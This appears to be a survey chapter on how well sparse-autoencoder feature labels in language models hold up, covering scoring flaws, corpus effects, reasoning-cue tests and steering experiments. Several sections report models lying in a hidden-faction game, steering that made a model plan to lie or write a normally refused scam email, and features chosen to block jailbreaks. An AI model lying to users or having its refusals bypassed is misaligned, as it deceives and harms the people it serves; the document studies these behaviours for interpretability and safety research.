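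Work on neurons had already shown how much this matters. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". The score they were examining used five texts with strong activations and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

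1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The description would therefore almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about half of what it covers.

Huang and colleagues then tested real descriptions, which GPT-4 had written for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each description had scored at least 0.8 in simulation. For each neuron, they had a language model list words and phrases that fit the description and put them into new sentences. They also collected text on which the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered it. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions (sensitivity, as used here), and the descriptions covered 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired (specificity). One neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday. Among these high-scoring neurons, higher simulation scores did not go with better results on the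 new test (the correlation was −0.1). Autoencoder features may do better than neurons, but the simulation score misses these errors because of how its test texts are chosen, so it would miss them in features too.

Negatives can also be easy to identify for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied the marked passages that scorers see in fuzzing. In the runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features, passages on which the feature fired had 1.9 marked tokens on average, while negatives had 3.6. The software marked only the stronger activations in positive passages, but based the number of marks in negatives on all activations, including weak ones.

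Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks, without using the description or the text. Given how many marks the negatives had, the rule averaged 96.9% correct across the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for language models given the descriptions. A version without that information still got 90.2% correct on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and removing this cue did not change the score level of the one model whose results Chen rechecked. The study also did not show that published comparisons between features are wrong. But a scorer could get a high fuzzing score without using the description, so the score alone is weak evidence that the description is right. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score that a rule can achieve without using the description.

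### Descriptions that change with the dataset

If a description depends on what happens to occur together in a corpus, a different corpus should sometimes produce a different description. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found many cases of this in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In text from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that most strongly activated the same neuron began with a date and described an event. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

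Each list would suggest a clear label, which would probably pass a test on more sentences from the same source. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also looked at random directions in BERT's activation space, which have no special role in the model. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that in this setting a convincing description doesn't distinguish a real neuron from a random direction.

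Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The datasets also occupy different regions, so each has its own group of similar sentences at the far end of a direction. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

Autoencoder features should be less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence, so every dataset yields ten top-activating sentences, even if the neuron has nothing to do with that dataset. A sparse feature is inactive on most text and may have no examples in an unsuitable dataset. But its inactivity there doesn't show what would activate it elsewhere. Puri and colleagues found that their dataset lacked some concepts, such as line breaks, which left gaps in the feature descriptions. Held-out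 text from the same dataset would lack the same concepts.

The choice of corpus also affects autoencoder features' scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B on four collections of text: two general ones, the Pile and C4, plus Wikipedia and computer code. For Pythia, the average detection score only ranged from 0.655 to 0.688, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. Stable differences between features accounted for only about 15% of the variation in detection scores and about 3% in simulation scores. The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than chance would predict.

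Some of this variation may come from the features themselves, since a feature for legal language would reasonably score differently on court documents and on code. But that can't easily explain the differences between two general collections. Scores were also unstable when the researchers drew new examples from the same corpus, so part of the apparent effect of the corpus is probably sampling noise. The results are therefore better evidence that a single score is unreliable than that features change meaning between corpora.

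### Why abstract features are harder to test

Templeton and colleagues warn that sensitivity is harder to measure for more abstract features. One reason is that an abstract concept can take many forms. A Golden Gate Bridge feature is easy to test in several languages because the bridge has a name and a Wikipedia article in each. Deception can take the form of a forged receipt, a misleading graph, a true statement that leaves something out, or a friendly message from a thief, and nobody has a complete list. A language model asked to write deceptive passages is likely to produce typical ones, which tend to contain the usual cues.

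A feature's overall sensitivity depends on how often the concept comes with its cue, so even precise measurements for each group of texts are not enough to calculate it. In the four-group example, the feature fires on 95% of reasoning with the phrase and 8% of reasoning without it. If half of all reasoning contains the phrase, sensitivity is about 52%. If a tenth does, it is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 8%, or about 17%. For a concept such as deception, nobody knows how often the cue is present, and the share may be very different in novels, emails and a language model's own output.

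It can also be hard to tell whether the concept is present. It's easy to check whether a passage mentions a particular bridge, but whether a salesperson's praise for a car is deceptive depends on the car and on what the salesperson believes, and the text may not include either. Cases without the usual cues are often the hardest to judge, so a tester who keeps only the clear cases may discard the ones that would distinguish the concept from the cue.

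### Look-alike tests as a first filter

Defenders of look-alike tests can reply that these tests are still needed, because a feature that doesn't fire reliably on near copies of its own examples is unlikely to be a good detector of anything broader. Harder tests of such a feature would have little point. Tian and colleagues' method needs only one request to a small language model per feature, so it can screen thousands of features with little compute.

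This is a good argument for doing look-alike tests first, but not for relying on them alone. In an invented example, 100 features are labeled "reasoning". Ten of them follow reasoning, 50 follow a cue, and 40 are unreliable. If 95% of the first two kinds and 10% of the unreliable ones pass the tests, about 61 features remain. The share that follow reasoning rises only from 10% to about 16%, because the tests remove most of the unreliable features but keep nearly all the cue features.

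Look-alikes are also needed as a control in harder tests. If a feature doesn't fire on reasoning without the phrase, that counts against the label "reasoning" only if the feature fires reliably on text that has both. Otherwise, it might not have fired on those texts even with the phrase.

Ranking features by how often they fire on generated look-alikes, then keeping the top scorers, would be risky. A generator can reproduce a fixed phrase exactly, so a feature that depends only on that phrase should fire nearly every time. A feature that responds to a line of argument across a long passage may not fire on some short imitations because they leave out part of the argument. The phrase feature would then rank higher, even though the argument feature is closer to what its label describes.

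## Do abstract features survive tests that separate a concept from its usual wording?

Researchers have tested few features with abstract labels this way, and most of those failed. In the most thorough study, Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried to activate candidate reasoning features by putting typical reasoning phrases in text that contains no reasoning. They also tried to stop the features from activating by rewording text that does contain reasoning. No feature passed both tests. How much we can conclude about abstract features from this depends on which candidates they chose and whether a genuine reasoning feature could have passed.

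### Criteria and candidates

Ma and colleagues count something as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

1. It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
2. It does not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. It keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

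Earlier searches for reasoning features had mostly relied on the first criterion, and Ma and colleagues used it to choose their candidates. They took 1,000 samples of written-out reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each one. The reasoning came either from solutions to hard mathematics problems or from worked answers to questions on many subjects. They ranked features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

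d = (average on reasoning − average on general text) / standard deviation within the groups

If the averages are 12 and 10 and the standard deviation is 4, d is (12 − 10) / 4 = 0.5. The researchers kept the 100 features with the highest d. In the main experiments, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the features separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

The study covers 22 configurations. Fourteen test seven choices of model and layer on each of the two sets of reasoning texts. Six use older models, and the last two replace Cohen's d with other ways of ranking features.

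### Inserting trigger words

Token injection tests the second criterion. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning texts, then inserted a few of them into 500 general passages. They did this in eight ways, such as putting three words at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting one three-word phrase. They calculated d between the altered passages and 500 unaltered ones, and classified the feature by the largest of the eight effects. An effect was large if d was at least 0.8, medium from 0.5 and small from 0.2. They called a feature "context-dependent" if its largest effect was below 0.2 or not statistically significant.

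Between 45% and 90% of candidates showed at least a small effect across the 14 main configurations, and between 43% and 96% did across all 22. The table shows the shares in the two most extreme categories.

| Model | Layer | Mathematics: large effect | Mathematics: context-dependent | General questions: large effect | General questions: context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 | 54% | 21% | 47% | 17% |
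| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 23% | 55% | 33% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 | 38% | 25% | 29% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 58% | 10% | 46% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 63% | 10% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 | 66% | 11% | 39% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 46% | 23% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 37% | 17% | 26% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 8% | 54% | 6% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 2% | 44% | 1% | 57% |

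The 45–90% range includes some very slight effects. If activations follow a bell curve and the effect size d is 0.2, a random altered passage activates the feature more strongly than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a d of 0.8, it does so 71% of the time. For large effects alone, the range in the main configurations is 23–66%.

In Gemma-3-4B, inserting a few words before or into general text had a larger effect on the mathematics features than real mathematical reasoning did, with an average d of 1.40 to 1.47 against about 0.9. In the two Gemma 2 models, the inserted words had a smaller effect than real reasoning, with an average d of 0.21 to 0.29 against 0.60 to 0.76, so most of those features were responding to something that the inserted words did not supply.

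Averages over features can also misrepresent the typical feature. For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, Ma and colleagues report that injection raised the mean activation on general text from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, which closed only about a third of the gap. A few features with very high activations probably account for most of the rise in the mean.

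The number of context-dependent candidates follows no obvious pattern across layers or models. Layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B has far more than layers 17 and 27. Gemma-3-12B has more than Gemma-3-4B in five of the six comparisons, but Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, has about as many as the best layer of Gemma-3-12B. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 autoencoders also come from different releases, so we can't tell from the table whether features in more capable models depend less on particular words.

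### Searching for counterexamples

A feature that isn't activated by inserting three words can still depend on a longer phrase or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini used each feature's trigger words and some of the examples that activated it most strongly to generate a hypothesis about what pattern the feature detects. In each round, it wrote five passages that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning that had strongly activated the feature.

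A passage without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above half of its highest activation on those reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum, so slight failures of either kind did not count. The search stopped after three of each or after ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict based on all the evidence. It judged none of the 248 features from the main configurations to be genuine, with high confidence in 236 of those verdicts. It also found no genuine features among the 126 from the other configurations.

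Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature in Gemma-3-4B fires on the "I" in "First, I need to". It fired as strongly on a passage about wiping crumbs off a table as on a worked solution, and it did not fire on a paraphrase that added 2 marbles to 7 without using the phrase. "Reasoning" is clearly the wrong label for this feature, but the feature may well be monosemantic, with a stock phrase as its single meaning.

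Ma and colleagues published full results for 20 features from one configuration. Gemini described most of them as detecting a phrase or a grammatical pattern, but a few descriptions read like lists. According to Gemini, one feature fires on "cube", "rectangle" and "category" as well as adverbs such as "accurately", and another fires on words including "birds", "eggs", "tax" and "interface". When an abstract label fails, the feature may have a simpler meaning, several meanings, or one that nobody has identified.

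Other counterexamples are weaker. In one of the passages that supposedly contain no reasoning, somebody works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for the pre-drilled holes. Many people would call that reasoning. Conversely, some of the paraphrases that are supposed to contain reasoning leave it out. One only states that the ethical risks of AI development are greatest when developers collect data. A genuine reasoning feature should not activate on that sentence, yet the search counted it as a failure when the feature didn't. Ma and colleagues report no human ratings of the counterexamples, so we don't know how common these problems are.

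### Why sparsity might favour cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect autoencoders to pick up cues. Suppose the activation vector on a reasoning text has two parts. One is a cue, such as the effect of the word "wait", which always lies along the same direction. The other depends on the details of the argument and spreads evenly over many directions. Suppose also that the autoencoder has a feature for each direction, all at right angles. If the vector has strength *x* along one of them, the size of the activation that minimises the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty is

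z = max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

The penalty shrinks every strength by λ/2 and removes any smaller than that. For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and both parts have an average squared length of 1. The cue has strength 1 along a single direction, so it shrinks to 0.7 and keeps 49% of its squared length. If the other part spreads over 4 directions, its typical strength along each is 0.5, and on average about 35% of its squared length survives. If it spreads over 100 directions, the typical strength is 0.1, and only about 0.04% survives.

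By the theorem, the surviving share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. Ma and colleagues proved a related result for TopK autoencoders. If these autoencoders keep only a few dozen features, they can't represent much of a pattern spread over thousands of directions. Unlike absorption, this effect doesn't require a competing narrower feature.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If all reasoning shared one, the autoencoder could keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. A real autoencoder also learns its directions during training, so it might find one for a common type of reasoning, such as dividing a quantity into equal shares. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments. It explains how features could come to follow cues but doesn't show that they must.

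### Whether a genuine feature could have passed

Chance alone contributes little to the injection test's results, even though the test takes the largest of eight effects. With 500 passages in each group, the random error in d is about 0.06, so a feature that didn't respond to the insertions would reach 0.2 in any of the eight attempts in fewer than 1% of cases. A more serious limitation is that Ma and colleagues compared altered text with unaltered text, not with text that had three random words inserted. In one configuration, putting the trigger words at the start worked best for about 70% of features. Without the random-word comparison, it is hard to tell how much of that effect came from the words themselves and how much from disturbing the opening of the passage.

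The search for counterexamples is also a demanding test. Over ten rounds, Gemini gets 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, so a feature that failed on 5% of attempts would produce at least three false positives about 46% of the time. But of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% reached three failures of each kind within two rounds, or at most ten attempts at each kind. If the counterexamples were valid, those features failed on at least 30% of attempts.

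Invalid counterexamples could accumulate just as quickly. If a third of the paraphrases left out the reasoning, even a perfect reasoning feature would produce three "false negatives" in about nine attempts. "False positives" would appear at the same rate if a third of the supposedly reasoning-free passages contained practical reasoning.

A positive control would help resolve this. Ma and colleagues could have run the same search on something known to follow reasoning, such as a detector built from careful human ratings, and counted how often Gemini wrongly rejected it. Neither the main text nor the appendices include such a control. If the 248 context-dependent candidates are treated as an independent random sample, and the search would pass every genuine feature, finding none suggests that at most about 1.2% of such candidates are genuine. The limit rises to about 12% if the search would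 pass only one genuine feature in ten, and the result sets no limit if the search would reject them all.

The way candidates were chosen also limits the result. Ranking features by contrast tends to favour features for the style of written-out reasoning. Cutting samples to 64 tokens may add to this bias, since a short sample can include the announcement of a plan but little of the plan itself. In the two Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics were also in the top 100 for general questions. A feature for general reasoning should have appeared in both lists, so most candidates were probably poor ones. The selection could also easily miss features for one kind of reasoning, such as Claude 3 Sonnet's addition feature, which distinguished two programs that differ by one letter.

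Lin and colleagues repeated the study's injection test on the DeepSeek model. Like the original, they found 46 features with large effects and 12 with medium effects. They also found 21 with small effects and 21 context-dependent, compared with 19 and 23 in the original. In their paraphrase test, the median robustness score rose steadily from the features with large injection effects to the context-dependent ones. The context-dependent features therefore seem to follow meaning somewhat more than the others do, a difference that is lost when features are classified only as "genuine" or "not genuine".

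Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some features may respond to both a cue and an aspect of reasoning, or that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. They provide strong evidence that a feature should not be labeled "reasoning" just because it activates more on reasoning text, but much weaker evidence that no reasoning features exist.

### When the autoencoder causes the failure

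A paraphrase can also stop a feature from firing even though the model still represents the concept. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for tiny changes to the input that would alter which features fire. In most of the scenarios they tested, they could manipulate the features without much effect on the language model's own activations. Those failures come largely from the autoencoder's encoder. They chose the changes to cause failures, so ordinary rewording may cause them less often.

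*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features in TopK autoencoders that look interpretable on their strongest examples can drop to zero when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. This happens mostly to rare features near the cutoff, because a TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest activations. For example, if *k* is 2 and three features have activations of 8, 5.1 and 5.0, the autoencoder keeps the first two. If a paraphrase changes the activations to 8, 5.0 and 5.1, the second feature drops to zero, although its activation before the cut fell by only 0.1.

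A failed paraphrase test is easier to interpret if researchers also report the feature's activation before the cutoff is applied. If the cutoff is just above 5.0, a feature that falls from 5.1 to 5.0 has barely missed it, while one that falls from 5.1 to 0.2 was probably responding to the wording. Near misses probably don't explain most of Ma and colleagues' results, because the team paraphrased the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and those activations are usually well above any cutoff.

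The distinction matters less to someone using the feature as a detector. If an email about a scam no longer activates a "deception" feature after rewording, the detector has missed it, whichever part of the system caused the failure.

### Features chosen to stop jailbreaks

Harmful intent is another abstract concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) looked for features to use against jailbreaks by comparing each harmful request on its own with the same request inside a "wrapper", surrounding text meant to make the model comply.

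They measured activations only on the words of the request, which were identical in both versions. This removes the difference in vocabulary that complicates most such comparisons. They averaged each feature's activation over those words, tested whether it shifted consistently between the versions, and ranked the features that passed. They selected features using only five wrapper attacks, but the defence also worked against other attacks, including some that rewrite the request completely. They concluded that the features are tied to "the jailbreak mechanism rather than surface-level formatting".

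However, the two versions also differ in where the request begins. The plain request starts at the first word of the user's text, while the wrapped request starts later. Lin and colleagues repeated the selection and found that 21 of the 25 resulting features fired almost exclusively at the first position of the plain prompt and did not fire on the same words inside a wrapper.

These 21 features cannot be detecting harmful intent, because the model processes text from left to right and its activations at the first token can't depend on anything that comes later. This also explains why Lin and colleagues measured a nonlocality of zero for all 21, since there is no earlier text for them to depend on. Steering with the features still improved the defence, but that doesn't show what makes them fire.

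Lin and colleagues ran their audit on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which they call the same model as in the original study, but it isn't one of the four models that Assogba and colleagues tested. A good defence in those models often took tens or hundreds of features, and the audit covers 25. The audit therefore shows that the selection method can pick out position markers, but not what share of the original features were position markers.

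The 21 features may also be slightly more complicated than the label "position marker" suggests. Assogba and colleagues discard any feature whose activation differs in more than 95% of the pairs, to avoid effects of the template. That filter would usually remove a feature that fired at the start of every plain request. If the audit applied the same filter, the 21 features must fire at the start of only some requests, perhaps depending on the first word, but this would not bring them any closer to detecting harm.

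The other four features did respond to the content of the request. Lin and colleagues did not test whether these features still respond to harmful intent when the wording changes, so labeling them as features about harm may or may not be accurate.

### Deception and emotion

No published study seems to have run both of Ma and colleagues' tests on a feature labeled "deception". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the second test by checking whether such features fire when a model lies without calling it a lie.

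In one study, researchers adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model reads a transcript where it is the hidden leader of one faction and the other players demand to know which side it is on. An honest answer would probably lose it the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once. The researchers then examined autoencoder features from Gemma Scope during these lies. Features with the automated labels "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate in most of the examples. Only one of the expected features, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

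The result is evidence that these labels are a poor way to choose a lie detector. It is weaker evidence about whether the features have a single meaning, because a feature for stories of betrayal could have one meaning and still not fire when the model itself lies.

The secrecy feature fired when the model lied, but this tests only its sensitivity. Every transcript of the game involves hidden roles, so a feature for secrecy should fire whether or not the model lies. To show that it detects lying, the feature would also have to stay inactive when the model had the same secret role and admitted it. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report that comparison. They describe their findings as preliminary, and many of the models played only a few games.

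Features that distinguish honest from deceptive conditions are easy to find when the wording differs too. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a small set of "deception-associated features" that switch almost completely between prompts with truthful instructions and prompts with deceptive ones. But the two kinds of instruction contain different words, so a feature that responded to those words could show the same switch. A better test would compare honest and deceptive answers to the same instruction, or express the instruction to deceive in many unrelated ways.

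The evidence on emotion has a similar weakness. People usually describe joy and fear in different words, and the datasets in the comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues don't separate the emotion from its vocabulary. In that comparison, autoencoder features separated emotions better than the model's original activations did, and widening the autoencoder from 16,000 to 65,000 features raised the score slightly, from 0.431 to 0.446. Encouragingly, the sadness feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a sentence with no word for sadness, but that was a single prompt.

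### Reading many features together

Even when no single feature tracks a concept, the concept might be recoverable from a group of features. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested this for deception by training probes on all the autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma-2-27B. These probes generally detected deception about as well as probes trained on the model's ordinary activations, or slightly worse. The features therefore retained information about deception but did not clearly make it easier to detect. The main exception was a setting where deception overlaps with signals about harm. There, using the features improved some of the probes.

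Groups of features can also rely on cues. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. The overall pattern of feature activations separated the cases where the model traded from those where it refused. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the features capture something about ethical decisions, but the labels of the features that differed most were about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The group could be detecting only how much a text resembles a trading order. Comparing its activations on honest and dishonest trades of the same size and format would test whether it detects anything more.

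Changes in the set of active features also don't reliably track changes in meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that how much the set of active features changed did not match how much the concept changed for people. Overlap between sets of features also agreed less well with how people organise concepts than cosine similarity did. These results are compatible with Karne's finding that an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share far more features than two unrelated sentences do. Overlap can be much higher for the same meaning than for a different one and still be a poor guide to small changes, such as the single word that turns an honest promise into a false one.

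## Does steering a feature confirm what it means?

Researchers often support a feature's label by steering, which means setting the feature's activation by hand and checking whether the model's output changes as the label predicts. Templeton and colleagues called their steering results "compelling evidence" that their labels match how Claude 3 Sonnet uses the features. Steering shows how a feature affects the output, but it is much weaker evidence about what activates the feature.

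### How clamping works

The usual form of steering is clamping, which overwrites a feature's activation with a chosen value. Lin and colleagues write it as

**x** → **x** + (γ f_max − **x** · **d**) **d**

Here **x** is the activation vector at one token, **d** is the feature's direction (with length 1), f_max is the feature's typical peak activation, and γ sets the strength. The formula replaces the component of **x** along **d** with γ f_max.

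For example, let **x** be (3, 4) and **d** be (0.6, 0.8), so that **x** · **d** = 5. If the peak activation is 6 and γ is 2, the target is 12. The formula adds 7 × (0.6, 0.8) to **x**, which gives (7.2, 9.6). A negative γ moves the vector in the opposite direction. Ma and colleagues used a simpler version that adds γ f_max **d** without first subtracting the existing component along **d**, which would give (10.2, 13.6).

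Clamping a feature seems to be a stronger test of its label than reading examples, because researchers write the label from texts on which the feature fires, then intervene on texts where it is inactive. These new texts may contain none of the cues the original examples shared. An effect that matches the label also shows that the feature's direction influences later layers, which no activation test can show.

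But the formula doesn't contain the encoder weights **w**, which determine when the feature fires. Clamping replaces the activation the encoder would have computed, so apart from the peak activation, which only sets the scale, the result would be the same even if the feature normally fired on completely different texts.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. They also clamped features for code errors and for addition.

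| Feature | Clamped to | Code in the prompt | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code error | 3 times its maximum | A correct function that adds 1 and 2 | An invented error message |
| Code error | −5 times its maximum | The same function with a misspelled variable | 3, as if the bug were not there |
| Code error | −5 times its maximum | The same buggy code, with a prompt for another line | The function again, without the bug |
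| Addition | 5 times its maximum | A function that multiplies 1 by 2 | 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum |

According to the invented message, Python cannot add one integer to another, but it can. This result fits the label "errors in code", but it fits "an error message comes next" equally well. The second result also fits both labels, because 3 is the obvious output once the error message is suppressed. The third result is harder to explain with the second label, since the model changed the code itself, but the researchers warn that this result depended on the details of the prompt.

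The addition result is better evidence, because the model gave the answer 3 before it explained anything. A feature that only promoted words such as "sum" would not have produced the correct total. But this is one example with very small numbers. A function that multiplies 4 by 5 would be a better test, because 9 is an unlikely answer unless the model adds.

Steering also changed behaviour relevant to safety. When a secrecy feature was set to five times its maximum activation, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Setting a scam email feature to ten times its maximum made the model write a scam email that it would normally refuse to write.

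In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it can't do this. When they clamped a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and said it could not forget it. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer, so a more honest answer is not enough to show that the steered feature represents honesty.

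### When a simpler feature has the same effect

Lin and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes a model go back and correct itself. The feature might represent uncertainty, or it might only make the word "Wait" more likely. Models trained to reason in writing often recheck their work after writing "Wait", so either kind of feature could lead to the same change in behaviour.

The effect on test scores could be large. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems and, whenever it writes "Wait" after a wrong answer, corrects a quarter of those answers. A feature that made it write "Wait" every time could raise its score to 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, if it spoiled no correct answers. The feature would only have triggered an ability the model already had. Ma and colleagues make the same argument and point to earlier work in which simple changes to a model's wording and the length of its output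 raised reasoning scores.

A useful control would be to insert "Wait" into the text by hand, without steering. If this had the same effect, there would be no reason to credit the feature with more than producing that word. Another control is to steer with other features, as Lin and colleagues did in an experiment on nonlocality. They simultaneously strengthened the 20% of an autoencoder's 65,536 features with the highest nonlocality, about 13,000 features. They did the same with the lowest 20% and with random sets of the same size.

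On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, steering high-nonlocality features improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for low-nonlocality features and 3.6 for random ones. Most of the improvement did not depend on which features were steered. The advantage of high-nonlocality features over random ones was 1.0 point, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.0 to 2.1.

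The table compares this result with three others, which use MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark of questions from many subjects.

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | High nonlocality | Low nonlocality | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 86.5% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU-Pro | 53.3% | 56.7% | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20, MMLU-Pro | 44.0% | 42.4% | 38.8% | 43.7% |
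| Qwen3-8B, layer 18, MMLU-Pro | 75.2% | 74.7% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

The second row covers only 120 questions, so its differences could easily be due to chance. In the other two models, steering gave no clear improvement. Lin and colleagues note that the unsteered DeepSeek model sometimes produces degenerate output, while the other two don't. Steering may therefore have helped mainly by preventing degenerate output, which it could do even if the features don't represent reasoning. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept and don't expect nonlocality to predict how useful a feature is for steering.

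Ma and colleagues steered three of their candidate reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, at twice the maximum activation. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Steered with feature 1053 | Steered with feature 0 | Steered with feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
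| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

None of the features improved either score, but this is weak evidence that they are unrelated to reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Two of the steered scores are below that, which suggests that steering stopped the model from answering properly. Steering even a genuine reasoning feature too strongly might do this, and the study tried only one strength.

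### The replication on Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude 3 Sonnet results on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used the Llama Scope autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per autoencoder. They multiplied a feature's direction by a coefficient, so a coefficient of 10 does not mean ten times the feature's maximum activation.

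The basic results reproduced. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. Steering with a coefficient of 2 changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. With a coefficient of −2, the model no longer gave coffee as the Brazilian crop in a Swedish breakfast.

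Steering also worked with some more abstract features. With a coefficient of 10, a feature for regret, mourning and sadness made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a sad story. A feature for hypothetical statements made it write "would have" even in a passage about photosynthesis. But the sadness feature fired most strongly on words such as "grief" and "sorrow", so its activations don't show whether it represents the emotion or just the words for it. The sad story doesn't show this either, since a few sad words at the start could lead the model to continue in the same tone.

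Other features were less predictable, and small changes in strength could change the result.

| Feature's label | Start of the text | Unsteered | Coefficient | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | 1 | Soccer, then basketball |
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | 2 | Tennis, then other sports |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | 5 | Coffee |
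| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | 6 or 8 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | 2, 5 or 10 | American robin |

At a coefficient of 8, the coffee and health feature also began to break the model's grammar, while other features had no visible effect below 10. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little influence.

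Ronge and colleagues show only one short continuation for each setting, which makes individual cases hard to interpret. The change from baseball to soccer might be specific to the tennis feature, or any small disturbance might cause it. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

Context affected when features fired, often in ways their labels did not describe. A feature labeled as referring to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fired after "drank" and "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone. Another fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A feature for exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on photographic exposure, and steering it negatively removed the word "exposure" from a passage about cameras.

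The example in the paper's title comes from a layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee", which fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model wrote about a coffin; steered with a coefficient of −20, it wrote "casket" instead. The feature therefore affected a string of letters but left the concept of a coffin intact. A feature labeled "Morocco" similarly fires on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

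In both cases, the activations and the effects match each other but not the label. The "coff" feature may even be monosemantic, with those four letters as its single meaning. A steering test that covered only drinks would probably have supported the wrong label, because suppressing "coff" also suppresses "coffee".

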